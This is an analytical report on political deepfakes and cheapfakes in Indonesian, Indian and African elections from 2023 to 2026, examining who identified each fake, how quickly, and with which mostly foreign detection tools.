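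People who had leaned towards Anies in November were less likely to believe the Paloh audio in February. Because the researchers measured this preference before the clip appeared, the clip cannot have caused it. These voters were right, but apparently out of loyalty, which would also lead them to reject an authentic recording that hurt their candidate. Political preference was less closely linked to belief in the Arabic speech. Supporters of Anies and of the third candidate, Ganjar Pranowo, seemed more sceptical of it, but the result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely than others to believe it. The survey did not measure whether either clip changed a vote.

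Later in 2024, a recording of a voice resembling Jokowi's appeared during the race for governor of Central Java. The speaker promised that the candidate Ahmad Luthfi would join Prabowo's cabinet if he won. ANTARA's *Rekaman suara mirip Joko Widodo terkait Ahmad Luthfi dipastikan hoaks* attributes the verdict that it was a hoax to Jokowi's aide, who said he was certain the voice was not Jokowi's. He may well have been right, but he would have had a motive to say so even if the recording had been real.

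### The finance minister and the teachers

On 7 August 2025, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, then Indonesia's finance minister, spoke about the education budget at a science and technology convention at the Bandung Institute of Technology. She said people on social media complained of low pay for teachers and lecturers, called this a challenge for state finances, and asked whether the state should fund all of it or society should contribute. A clip that later went viral, spreading on TikTok, X, YouTube and WhatsApp, appears to show her calling teachers a burden on the state. *Manifestasi Post Truth* (Marbun, 2025) gives a longer version of the invented line, in which teachers are a burden because they add no value to the economy.

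It is not known who made the clip. On 19 August, a ministry spokesman told the state news agency ANTARA (2025) that the minister had never made the statement. Researchers who followed the protests say the clip spread about two weeks before the protests peaked at the end of the month, so the ministry probably responded within days. The clip was fairly easy to check because the institute had put the whole speech on YouTube. *Sri Mulyani on low teachers' salaries* (Estherina, 2025) had already quoted from that recording on 9 August.

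The ministry called the video both a deepfake and an edited excerpt. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that the minister also called it the result of a deepfake, but said that someone had spliced together parts of her speech. Splicing alone would make it a cheapfake. Both descriptions could be correct if the maker cut up real footage and added a cloned voice for the crucial words, but neither statement includes the technical evidence needed to determine what kind of fake it was.

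An independent test apparently did take place. A thesis by David, a communication student at an Indonesian university, cites a news report in which the chairman of Mafindo, Indonesia's best-known fact-checking group, called the clip a deepfake after running it through several programs. These included Hive Moderation, from an American company, Sightengine, from a French company, and DeepFake-O-Meter, from an American university. The thesis gives no scores. This second-hand account is weak evidence that the clip is a deepfake, which most later commentary takes for granted, although the minister's words are not in doubt.

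### Did the video cause the looting?

In the early hours of 31 August, crowds looted Sri Mulyani's house in South Tangerang, near Jakarta. Some writers attribute this to the video. In Modern Diplomacy's *Deepfakes and the Fragility of Democracy* (2025), a commentator who was in Indonesia at the time writes that the clip circulated for days before protesters turned on the minister. Marbun concludes that the video mobilised the public. She based this on a close reading of the video, the official denials and their social context. Such a reading can explain why the message appealed to people, but it cannot establish what the looters had seen or why they went.

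The order of events fits the claim, but it also fits other explanations. Protesters were already angry about lawmakers' allowances when, on 28 August, a police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver. The looting came three days later. ARY News' *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows*, a report from the news agency AFP, attributes the unrest to his death and the allowances. Tempo's editorial *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025) blames layoffs, falling purchasing power and poor management of public money, and does not mention the video.

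People could evidently become targets without an AI-made video. Crowds also looted the home of Surya Utama, a lawmaker and television presenter known as Uya Kuya. He was the victim of a cheapfake, an old clip of him dancing with a caption implying that he was mocking complaints about lawmakers' pay. Another lawmaker whose house they looted, Ahmad Sahroni, had caused offence with a genuine remark, calling people who wanted to dissolve parliament stupid.

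Another possible explanation is that the looting was organised. In Investortrust's *Looting at Finance Minister Sri Mulyani's Home Reveals Coordinated Pattern* (2025), security staff and residents described waves of looters who came at about 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. and seemed to act on signals. If the attack was organised, the video may have helped to choose the target or recruit people, or it may have been irrelevant. Testimony from the looters would help to establish which. Police had detained several suspects by 3 September, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Police Arrest Looters at Finance Minister Sri Mulyani's Residence Amid Unrest* (2025), but the announcement does not link them to the clip.

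The most careful analysis is the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People*, by Ika Idris of Monash University's data and democracy research group in Indonesia. It argues that the video was effective because people already believed the elite was indifferent. Anger persisted after the denials, and even professors shared the clip. Idris's team examined 13,780 original posts and found that anger peaked between 28 and 30 August, after Affan's death and well over a week after the ministry's denial. This timing makes it plausible that the clip added to existing hostility, perhaps along with the minister's real comments about teachers' pay. It is also evidence against the idea that a faster verdict would have prevented the attack, because the public had the correct verdict 12 days before it happened.

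### Mafindo and everyday fact-checking in Indonesia

Mafindo is a non-profit organisation with a large volunteer network, and it publishes its checks on TurnBackHoax. CIVICUS cites its monitoring of synthetic media as an example of civil society's response to deepfakes. Most of the work concerns minor items that the international press never covers. In August 2025, for instance, a post claimed that Gibran, by then vice-president, had accused the media of twisting his promise of 19 million jobs. Mafindo searched for credible reports of the statement and found none, then submitted the post's picture to Hive Moderation.

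Within two days, the volunteer group's finding was in the communications ministry's daily hoax bulletin and on the website of a Central Java district, which republished the bulletin (PPID Sukoharjo, *11 Agustus 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian*, 2025). The bulletin gives the detector's score for the picture as 99.9% AI, but the evidence that Gibran never said the words is that a search for them found nothing.

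Newsrooms work in a similar way. PPID Sukoharjo's *28 Agustus 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025), a bulletin from later that month, reports that the magazine Tempo ran a fake video of an army officer through the same Hive tool and got a score of 98.6%. It also includes a case from the newspaper Kompas in which a detector would not have helped, because the footage was real. The video supposedly showed Prabowo meeting student demonstrators on 25 August, but it came from his visit to a primary school in Bogor in May.

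Since the election, fraud has taken up much of this capacity. Aribowo Sasmito, a co-founder of Mafindo, told AFP that his team was finding new deepfake scams every week. The News International's *Scammers use president's deepfakes to exploit Indonesians*, which carries the AFP report, describes a fabricated video of Prabowo handing out money that drew 7.5 million views. Another account had posted 100 videos since January, mostly deepfakes of the president offering cash. AFP's fact-checkers investigated. TikTok and Meta pay AFP and more than 100 other organisations for such work. Prothom Alo's *Indonesians swindled by scams using president deepfakes* reports that police arrested one man who had made 65 million rupiah (about $4,000) from a scam.

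In June 2026, a deepfake showed Sri Mulyani's successor, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, urging people to register for grants. The finance ministry again identified the fake, this time on Instagram (Nugraha (2026), in *Video of Minister Purbaya Urging Public to Register for Grant Assistance*). Indonesia's election supervisor is already preparing its staff for deepfakes in the 2029 election and wants clearer rules, according to Wisesa (2026), in *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI*.

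### Authorised deepfakes in India

Indian parties used this technology earlier than Indonesian ones. In February 2020, the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, had a contractor alter the lip movements in a video message by its local leader, Manoj Tiwari, so that he seemed to speak English and Haryanvi, a language of northern India. Party workers sent the altered videos to thousands of WhatsApp groups. Tiwari had approved them, but viewers had no way of knowing that he had not recorded those versions.

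By India's general election of April to June 2024, this had become an industry. In January 2024, a video deepfake of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, congratulated an old colleague on his memoirs and praised the government led by Karunanidhi's son. The rival AIADMK party released a speech in the cloned voice of its late leader, J. Jayalalithaa. As with Suharto, the audience knew the speakers were dead. Prime Minister Narendra Modi used AI to translate his Hindi speeches into other Indian languages.

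Personalised telephone calls are a harder case. Candidates paid firms to clone their voices and address voters by name. One of India's largest business messaging companies told the magazine WIRED that voters received more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. The company profits from the trade, so its figure deserves some caution. The candidate consents to such a call, but the person who answers may believe that the politician has really rung them. A detector could establish that the voice was synthetic, but not whether the candidate had authorised the message, which a fact-checker would need to know.

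### Deceptive clips in the 2024 campaign

In April 2024, clips appeared to show two Bollywood stars, Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, criticising Modi and asking people to vote for the opposition Congress party. Reuters reported that the clips drew more than half a million views within about a week. Both actors denied making the statements and complained to the police. Singh's clip used a real interview in which he had praised Modi, but replaced his voice with a cloned one. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found the original interview and ran the clip's audio through Itisaar, a detector developed with the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur. It did not become clear who made the clips, though a Congress spokesperson was among those who shared Singh's.

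The fake with the most serious legal consequences was made by cutting real footage, without AI. Later that month, Congress supporters circulated a video in which Amit Shah, the home minister, seemed to promise to abolish the quotas in education and public jobs that benefit disadvantaged castes and tribes. The footage came from a 2023 speech in the state of Telangana, in which he had promised to end a quota for Muslims there. Fact-checkers needed only the full recording to identify the edit. Police arrested several people, including a Congress social media coordinator, and summoned Telangana's chief minister for questioning. Many reports nevertheless called the video a deepfake, and Modi told a rally that his opponents were using AI to distort the words of BJP leaders.

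Ordinary editing and false captions were also much more common than AI in the material fact-checkers handled. BOOM published 258 fact-checks about the general election, and only 12 involved AI-generated material. BOOM checks what readers send in and what its staff notice, so it would rarely learn of cloned voices in private calls, but the gap is too large for this selection alone to explain.

The clearest opportunity for deceptive audio to influence voters came in the Maharashtra state election that November. On the evening before voting, the BJP publicised voice notes in which opposition politicians, including Supriya Sule, seemed to discuss using bitcoin to fund their campaign. Sule denied that the voice was hers. BOOM tested the recordings with a detector from TrueMedia, an American non-profit that closed two months later, and the detector rated most of them as probably fake. BOOM published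 its check on election day, which is fast for forensic work, but many people must have voted before they could read it.

### The Thiagarajan recordings

Indian politicians had already shown that an accusation of AI fakery can be as hard to assess as a fake. In April 2023, K. Annamalai, then the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, released a 26-second recording of a man who sounded like Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. The speaker claimed that relatives of the chief minister had amassed 300 billion rupees, about $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording machine-generated. Annamalai then released a second, clearer 56-second clip in which the same voice praised the BJP for separating party and government posts. Thiagarajan denied that recording too.

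The news site Rest of World asked three independent groups of specialists, including the volunteers WITNESS coordinates, to examine the clips. They reached no firm conclusion on the first clip, which was short and noisy and may have been altered. They judged the second authentic. Rest of World published these findings in July, more than two months after the second clip appeared. By then, Thiagarajan had lost the finance ministry in a reshuffle and taken charge of information technology.

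Commentators often cite the case as an example of the liar's dividend. That is reasonable for the second clip, because the specialists agreed with each other and contradicted the minister. But the allegation of corruption is in the first clip, and his denial of that one could be true. Even an authentic recording would prove only that he had made the claim, not that the money existed. The specialists also had to work with compressed copies, because Annamalai did not provide an original file or say who had made the recording.

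### State elections in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent disputes of the next two years were over posts from parties' official accounts. In September 2025, two months before the election in Bihar, the state's Congress branch posted an AI-generated video in which Modi's dead mother scolds him in a dream for exploiting her name. The makers did not try to pass it off as real. The BJP objected to its use of a dead woman, police in Delhi opened a case, and within about a week the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal.

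That same month the BJP's branch in Assam published AI-generated scenes of Muslims taking over the state, as a warning of what would happen if the party lost power. In February 2026, ahead of Assam's own election, the branch posted and then deleted a clip that combined footage of the chief minister holding a rifle with images of Muslim men as targets. Opponents treated both as incitement. It was clear from the start who was behind them, so better detectors would not have helped. Any remedy depended on whether a platform, court or election official would act against a governing party, and how soon.

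### Where the verdicts came from

| Case | Who released or spread it | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Indonesia** | | |
| Suharto video, 2024 | Golkar, openly | None needed |
| Prabowo cartoon, 2024 | His campaign, openly | None needed |
| Jokowi "speaking Mandarin", 2023 | Unknown maker | Original 2015 speech |
| Jokowi voice in Central Java, 2024 | Unknown maker | Jokowi's aide |
| Sri Mulyani on teachers, 2025 | Unknown maker | Ministry, full speech, Mafindo with foreign detectors |
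| Purbaya grant scam, 2026 | Unknown maker | Finance ministry |
| **India** | | |
| Thiagarajan recordings, 2023 | BJP state leader | Three specialist groups, one clip unresolved |
| Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa, 2024 | Their parties, openly | None needed |
| Film-star endorsements, 2024 | Unknown makers, some Congress politicians | Actors, and BOOM with original footage and an Indian detector |
| Amit Shah on quotas, 2024 | Congress supporters | Full speech; no AI involved |
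| Maharashtra voice notes, 2024 | BJP publicised them | Denial, and BOOM with an American detector |
| Modi's mother, 2025 | Congress in Bihar, openly | None needed |

In both countries, video was easier to verify than audio because journalists could usually find the original. Audio recordings of supposedly private conversations had no original to compare, so fact-checkers had to rely on detectors and on denials from people with a stake in the matter. Many of those detectors were foreign. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a shared service for fact-checkers, has used the commercial tools Hiya and Hive, for example on a Philippine clip described in VERA Files' *Fact check circulating video on DSWD educational cash aid fake*.

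India has more expertise of its own than Indonesia, including at least one domestic detector in use and a specialist unit that other countries consult. Political backing for deceptive clips was also more visible in India, where party officials repeatedly published or shared them, and police became involved even when the fake was made with ordinary editing. In the Indonesian cases, the government or a politician's staff more often gave the first verdict. These verdicts came quickly, and the full recording confirmed the one in Sri Mulyani's case, but people who distrust the government have little reason to accept such a verdict when no recording exists.

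## What happened in African elections, and who identified the fakes?

The hardest cases in India and Indonesia were recordings of supposedly private conversations. Nigeria's presidential election in February 2023 led to two more such recordings. Fact-checkers judged within a day that one was fabricated. The other was probably authentic, although the politician's media office called it a deepfake.

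### Nigeria in 2023

On 24 February, the day before the vote, an audio file spread on social media that seemed to capture Atiku Abubakar, the main opposition candidate, plotting with his running mate and a state governor to rig the election with the electoral commission's help. Shibayan's *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election* (2023), published by the Nigerian news site TheCable, concluded the same day that someone had doctored the audio. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections*, from a research centre in Abuja, reached the same conclusion, but nobody has identified who made the file.

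Sources disagree about how the fake was made. Atiku's spokesman blamed AI, according to Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives*, and a technology expert quoted by the newspaper Leadership (2023) also thought the voices were cloned. But Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections* reports that analysts found pieces of earlier speeches joined together, with mismatched voices and changing backgrounds. That would make it a cheapfake, though the same article calls it a deepfake.

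A same-day verdict is fast, but the polls opened the next morning. Dubawa later wrote that such corrections did little to change the minds of voters who already believed the story. This is the impression of fact-checkers, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Five weeks after the vote, a recording emerged of a phone call in which Peter Obi, who had come third, asked the preacher David Oyedepo for help with Christian voters and called the election a religious war. The head of Obi's media office said it was a deepfake. Within hours, another member of the team confirmed that it was authentic and complained only that opponents were taking it out of context, as News Central's *Nigeria’s Labour Party in Disarray Over Alleged Leaked Phone Conversation* reports. The news agency PRNigeria (2023) ran the call through the Deepware scanner, which found no sign of AI, and sent it to three voice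 specialists, who separately judged the voices real. One of them worked for an intelligence service, which was not a neutral employer in a dispute between the opposition and the governing party. The team member's admission is better evidence. Dubawa still later listed the call among the claims that fact-checkers had debunked.

The scanner adds little in either case. The Abuja research centre had also run the Atiku audio through Deepware, which its makers market mainly for video. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a fact-checker at Dubawa, said that some journalists had misused a video tool, which she did not name, to judge audio. She also dropped some audio claims during the 2023 election because she could not be sure of them. A colleague at another organisation said that comparing a suspicious clip with a politician's known speech could take a week, and sometimes months.

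### Nigeria before the 2027 election

Nigeria votes again in early 2027, and the best-documented fake of the campaign is a set of three WhatsApp voice notes. A voice resembling that of President Bola Tinubu says he will make insecurity in the south-east worse, and that ending it would leave his party unable to raise election funds. The notes spread in late May 2026 in a TikTok video that seemed to show the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, playing them and reacting. Copies soon reached Facebook, X and WhatsApp. On 27 May, Tinubu's spokesman demanded that Otse be prosecuted.

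The presidency had accused the wrong man. ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’* reports that fact-checkers at the Nigerian investigative reporting centre found the original on the activist's Instagram page. In that version, the activist plays a genuine campaign clip in which Tinubu tells voters not to re-elect him if he fails to provide electricity. Someone had kept the opening and replaced the clip with the voice notes. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, does not reflect the correction and says that the activist circulated the audio.

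Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) reports that the speaker never paused for breath and that one sentence broke off in the middle of a word before the tone changed. Dubawa then ran the three notes through a detector from the American company Hiya that scores authenticity out of 100, and they scored 45, 2 and 48. As a control, it tested two genuine speeches by Tinubu, which scored 97 and 77.

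That control makes the scores much more informative. Kunle Adebajo, an investigative editor in Nigeria, advises colleagues to try each tool on one file they know to be authentic and one they know to be AI-made. Dubawa ran only the first of these tests. But the speeches came from television, while the notes had supposedly passed through WhatsApp and then a TikTok video. Compression along the way could lower a real voice's score too, so a genuine voice note sent by the same route would have been a fairer comparison. Scores of 45 and 48 are not decisive on their own, and the original Instagram video is stronger evidence that the clip was fabricated.

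On 4 June, about a week after making his mistaken accusation, the spokesman announced that police had arrested a man in Benin City suspected of making the audio (TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026)). The TikTok video had only 211 likes by 29 May. Readers had also sent Dubawa a WhatsApp copy to check, but nobody outside WhatsApp can count how many people heard the audio there.

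Other fakes had larger visible audiences. A deepfake of Donald Trump announcing changes to immigration rules for Nigerians drew 871,000 views on X. On 10 July 2025, the day Obi denied having met the late military ruler Sani Abacha, an account on X posted a picture of the two men having tea, which had about 134,000 views eight days later. Dubawa and PRNigeria found that AI had produced the picture. The account's owner described himself as a "reputation builder and seller", which suggests money may have been a motive, although nobody has shown who paid.

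The fake most likely to get someone killed was an invented news broadcast about the Nigerian army, not a candidate. It appeared in June 2025, days after gunmen killed more than 100 people in Yelwata, in Benue state. The broadcast showed soldiers guarding cattle in the town, and its presenter said the army valued cows over human lives. Nigeria has a long and violent conflict between farmers and herders. Dubawa describes a woman from Yelwata who saw the clip on Facebook and believed it. By the time she shared it with someone who checked such claims, it had already spread on WhatsApp and Telegram. PRNigeria debunked it, but whether it contributed to any violence is unknown.

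Labels do not always prevent viewers from being misled. Dubawa's *Despite disclaimer, AI video of Tinubu responding to Trump misleads many* (2026) describes a clip whose caption said it was fictional. The clip had 95,000 views by 21 February 2026, and several commenters still believed it showed the president. Politicians spread AI-made material too. In June 2026, a former senator posted a picture of kidnappers returning a dead general's body to his family, and Dubawa (2026) used visual inconsistencies and image detectors to identify it as AI-made.

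### Authentic footage called fake

Nigerians now also dispute recordings of real events. In October 2026, the human rights lawyer Chidi Odinkalu claimed that Tinubu had not attended the launch of his campaign council and that the speech was pre-recorded, citing unnatural transitions in the video. allAfrica's *Odinkalu Makes Inaccurate Claim Over Tinubu's APC Campaign Council Appearance* (2026) carries a newspaper's confirmation, published the next day, that the president had been there, which settled the question more convincingly than any software could have.

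A month later, President Tinubu's political adviser said that AI had produced several viral videos of crowds chanting in Hausa that they did not want Tinubu, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). He offered only the general point that AI can do such things. This looks like an attempt to gain the liar's dividend, but it would be one only if the videos are authentic, which nobody appears to have established. Forgery is also plausible. A Dubawa editor says in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, that parties already use forged crowds to exaggerate their support.

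The electoral commission has announced a unit to detect deepfakes. The unit will start with a credibility problem because the commission's own preliminary voter register reportedly contains photographs that look AI-generated.

### Ghana in 2024

On 3 December 2024, four days before Ghana's election, Facebook and YouTube accounts posted a supposed leaked recording of Mahamudu Bawumia, the governing party's presidential candidate, insulting voters. A copy appeared on TikTok the next day. The Ghanaian fact-checkers GhanaFact published their assessment on 6 December, the day before the vote, and called the audio "likely to be inauthentic". PolitiFact, the American site that reported these dates, adds that most news media did not cover the recording.

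A similar clip of Bawumia's opponent, John Mahama, spread on WhatsApp. Dubawa, which also works in Ghana, tried three detectors (Hive Moderation, Resemble AI and Deepware) on the election's suspicious audio and got inconsistent results. Its staff judged the clips by comparing their speech patterns and intonation with those in earlier interviews. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that some of the false audio involved simple editing and was easy to debunk, while other clips were more sophisticated. Both main candidates were targets, so even if the recordings persuaded some voters, it is hard to say who gained.

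### South Africa in 2024 and 2026

Some of the best-known fakes in South Africa relied on the authority of foreigners. Before the national election of May 2024, a video on X showed Donald Trump apparently endorsing uMkhonto weSizwe, the new party of former president Jacob Zuma. Zuma's daughter was among those who shared it. In another video, Joe Biden seemed to threaten sanctions if the governing African National Congress (ANC) won. A journalist could check both without a detector, because real statements like these would have been headline news in the United States. Zuma's party won nearly 15% of the vote, but there is no evidence that the Trump video contributed.

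Before the municipal elections of 4 November 2026, a researcher at the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, a South African group that monitors social media, described fake videos of both Americans and one of Nelson Mandela advising people not to vote for the ANC. Like the Suharto video in Indonesia, the Mandela clip showed a man everyone knew to be dead, but it opposed his own party. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*, reports that the group also found AI-made posts and party score cards on Facebook, X and TikTok. The group identified six commonly used AI tools and estimated that a fake could cost less than a mobile data bundle. It is unclear how many people saw these items or how quickly anyone checked them.

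Unlike most of its counterparts, South Africa's electoral commission has a formal arrangement with the platforms. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and a local media-monitoring organisation, following a similar framework in 2024. The commission's chief electoral officer said the partnership gives it direct access to the companies and allows immediate action. X, where the Trump endorsement had circulated, is not a partner.

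### Namibia in 2024

Namibia Fact Check and the policy institute that runs it monitored misinformation for five months around the country's November 2024 election. WhatsApp was the main channel for false election content, and TikTok was a new one. Parties, politicians and their supporters all spread such content, and local news outlets sometimes amplified it by reporting events without checking the claims.

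CIVICUS, which draws on this monitoring, concludes that there were no verified deepfakes but many cheapfakes. They included forged letters, an audio clip of a candidate making vulgar tribalist remarks, and a video in which Biden appeared to endorse Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, the governing party's candidate. The best known was a picture of Nandi-Ndaitwah collapsing on stage at a rally, which circulated from late October. It was part of a longer campaign that used her age and sex to suggest she was unfit to govern. She won with 58% of the vote and became the country's first woman president.

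The finding of no deepfakes is uncertain, because CIVICUS calls the collapse picture a cheapfake in its text and an "AI-generated / Deepfake image" in the caption. If AI made the picture, it was a deepfake, however crude. The editor of Namibia Fact Check also told CIVICUS that his team saw AI-generated disinformation during the campaign, though it was basic and detectable. It is safer to conclude that nobody noticed a sophisticated deepfake in Namibia. The distinction hardly mattered for the candidate, because the picture's message depended on an old prejudice about women in power.

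### Burkina Faso, where there was no election

Deepfakes can also promote a ruler who does not face voters. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup, and his government postponed the elections it had promised for 2024. *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, from the South African research institute ISS African Futures, finds that posts glorifying him often come from outside the country.

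Some of these fakes also involve Nigerian politicians. In May 2025 a video appeared to show Obi addressing Traoré. Dubawa, quoted by TheCable, found that its maker had put false audio over footage of a media address about Nigerian governance. Another fake showed Traoré warning Tinubu. Nigerian fact-checkers tested the Burkinabe leader's voice with a detector from Hiya, an American company, and got an inconclusive score of 56 out of 100 (Dubawa). It is not public whether the detector was trained on any voices like his.

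### The checks compared

| Case | Maker | Where it spread | Who checked it, and how | Time to first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atiku audio, Nigeria, 2023 | Unknown | Social media | TheCable; a research centre, using Deepware | Same day |
| Obi call, Nigeria, 2023 | None (probably authentic) | Social media | PRNigeria, using Deepware and voice specialists | About a day |
| Collapse picture, Namibia, 2024 | Unknown | Social media and messaging apps | Namibia Fact Check's monitoring | Unclear |
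| Bawumia audio, Ghana, 2024 | Unknown | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | GhanaFact and other local checkers | Three days |
| Obi and Abacha picture, Nigeria, 2025 | Unknown; partisan accounts posted it | X | Dubawa and PRNigeria | Unclear |
| Tinubu voice notes, Nigeria, 2026 | One suspect arrested | TikTok, Facebook, X, WhatsApp | ICIR, using the original video; Dubawa, using Hiya | Within days |

Local organisations reached all of these verdicts, and fairly quickly where the timing is clear. But the table makes their record look better than it is, because it omits claims that fact-checkers had to abandon without a verdict. It also omits anything fact-checkers never came across, which is a serious gap in countries where so much political talk takes place in private groups and on the radio.

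### Radio and private messages

Radio is still the most common source of news in Africa. Across 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, the survey network Afrobarometer found that 59% of people get news from it at least a few times a week. The figure was 53% for television, 50% for social media, 38% for other internet sources and 13% for newspapers. Radio is also more accessible than other media to women, rural residents, and poorer and less-educated people. However, in 28 countries that Afrobarometer has surveyed since 2014, the share of regular listeners fell by 10 percentage points in a decade.

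Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, explains that listeners often send audio clips to community radio producers through WhatsApp, and that producers sometimes broadcast them unverified during call-in programmes. A cloned voice can therefore reach a station's audience by deceiving one producer who is working to a deadline.

Tools built for public posts lack information they need at each stage of such a journey. WhatsApp encrypts a voice note on the sender's phone, and only the recipients' phones can decrypt it, so no detector on the company's servers can analyze it. Platforms also look for groups of accounts that post similar wording at similar times, but one cousin forwarding a note to another does not produce that pattern. Ohamadike imagines someone playing the note aloud to 50 people in a minibus, none of whom would be included in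 a view count.

If a station then broadcasts the clip, the broadcast doesn't carry any signed metadata from the file. An inaudible watermark might survive if the generator added one, but someone would have to record the programme and run the right software to find it. There is no post to label or remove, and listeners may never see a correction on a website. Detection from a recording of the broadcast would also be harder because WhatsApp's compression, the studio's equipment and the radio transmission all alter the sound.

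This account convincingly shows a weakness, but not yet a large harm. In the cases from Nigeria, Ghana and Namibia, false audio or pictures spread through WhatsApp, and none involved a broadcast of a cloned politician. Such broadcasts may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because so few people monitor local stations.

Nigeria has more than 500 languages, which makes fakes harder to check but sometimes helps expose them. TheCable publishes some of its fact-checks in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin as well as English. Dubawa's collection of AI clips includes one of Tinubu giving an address in Hausa, which he does not speak well. A Nigerian listener might notice that at once, but a detector that analyses only the sound does not check which languages a speaker knows.

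### What Dubawa's tools can and cannot do

Dubawa, which belongs to the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Abuja, introduced a chatbot and an audio platform in May 2024. Users type a claim into the chatbot on Dubawa's website or on WhatsApp. It searches Dubawa's past fact-checks and, according to GIJN, current information from the web, then returns a verdict. The chatbot's developers first trained a model to recognise which sentences make factual claims.

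The chatbot had checked more than 6,000 claims and had users in over 32 African countries by July 2026, according to its lead developer, quoted in *Building AI That Knows Africa* (Ismail, 2026). That is about eight claims a day, a small number compared with Nigeria's 148 million active internet subscriptions. A media researcher at Dubawa's parent organisation told Ismail that before she had the chatbot, her monitoring work sometimes took days. But the chatbot only helps users who already have doubts and an internet connection, and someone who hears a voice note in a family group may have neither.

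Dubawa's audio platform records Nigerian and Ghanaian radio stations, converts speech to text, picks out statements that may be false and ranks them for human fact-checkers, according to a project poster by Akinremi. One of Dubawa's staff told The Mirror Online that it built the platform because people say misleading things on the radio and nobody follows up. The platform is useful because a small team cannot listen to hundreds of stations.

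Both tools help check claims, but neither can detect whether a recording is fake. If a station broadcast the Tinubu voice notes, the audio platform could transcribe them and flag the remark about insecurity as worth checking, but the transcript would omit the breathing, pitch and background noise that might reveal a clone. A fact-checker would then have to upload the original recording to a detector, and the detectors named in Dubawa's published checks are mostly foreign. In 2023, Nigerian fact-checkers also relied on foreign software to find claims, using tools from the British charity Full Fact with support from Google's philanthropic arm (Wilkinson, 2023, *Nigerian fact checkers fight election misinformation with Full Fact's AI Tools*).

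People and cooperation are the stronger part of local capacity. Twelve Nigerian organisations worked as a coalition in 2023, according to the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Ghana had a coalition in 2024, and Namibia Fact Check coordinated one with money from Google and support from Africa Check, a continent-wide fact-checking organisation. But the head of Dubawa's parent organisation said in September 2026 that falsehoods often spread faster than fact-checkers can respond, and called for wider access to verification tools (allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026)).

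### Do cheapfakes still outnumber deepfakes?

CIVICUS thinks cheapfakes dominated in much of the Global South in 2024, and the evidence from Namibia supports this, subject to the doubt about the collapse picture. In Nigeria in 2023, supporters of several candidates shared conventionally edited videos and photographs, and the most damaging audio of the campaign may also have been conventionally edited. No one seems to have counted the AI-generated material in African election fact-checks, as BOOM did for its fact-checks of the Indian election.

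In reporting from 2026, Dubawa's editor says that AI-driven disinformation is becoming commonplace in Nigeria, and the list of cases is certainly longer and more varied than in 2023. But a list of deepfakes can't show how common they are relative to other fakes. The routine output of fact-checkers is a better guide, and it shows that older methods persist. After gunmen kidnapped pupils and teachers in Oyo state in May 2026, Africa Check (2026) examined one video that supposedly showed students being tortured and another that supposedly showed a new attack. Both had been online for weeks before the events they were said to show. Its other Nigerian items from that time include false text posts about the release of the hostages and about police recruitment.

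Cheapfakes therefore probably still outnumber AI fakes, at least in Nigeria, though the evidence is a handful of examples rather than a count. Since 2023, AI fakes have become a routine part of fact-checkers' work there. It is unclear whether the balance has shifted in Namibia, where the evidence is two years old, or in South Africa, where monitors have described AI content without saying how much ordinary editing they found.

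## Where are detection tools, training data and forensic experts, and who can use them?

Most of the detectors that fact-checkers used in Indonesia, India and Africa belong to organisations in the United States. Fact-checkers in other countries can still use a detector that runs on a website. Dubawa, for example, scored the Tinubu voice notes with a tool from the American company Hiya within about a week. The owner's location matters more indirectly, because owners decide what to charge, which languages to collect training data in and how long to keep a service running, and they tend to decide with their main customers in mind. Sam Gregory of WITNESS said in WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024) that developers had put particular markets first.

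### Detectors and their terms of access

The table lists some of the best-known detectors, with a recent example of a fact-checker in Indonesia, India or Africa using each one.

| Detector | Operator | Access | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiya | Company, United States | Commercial | Dubawa, Nigeria, 2026 |
| Hive Moderation | Company, United States | Commercial | Mafindo and Tempo, Indonesia, 2025 |
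| Resemble AI | Company, United States | Commercial | Dubawa, Ghana, 2024 |
| Reality Defender | Company, United States | Commercial, at a price small groups struggled to pay in 2024 | None among the cases above |
| Sightengine | Company, France | Commercial | Mafindo, Indonesia, 2025 |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | University at Buffalo, United States | Free | Mafindo, Indonesia, 2025 |
| TrueMedia | Georgetown University, United States | Free, on request | BOOM, India, 2024 |
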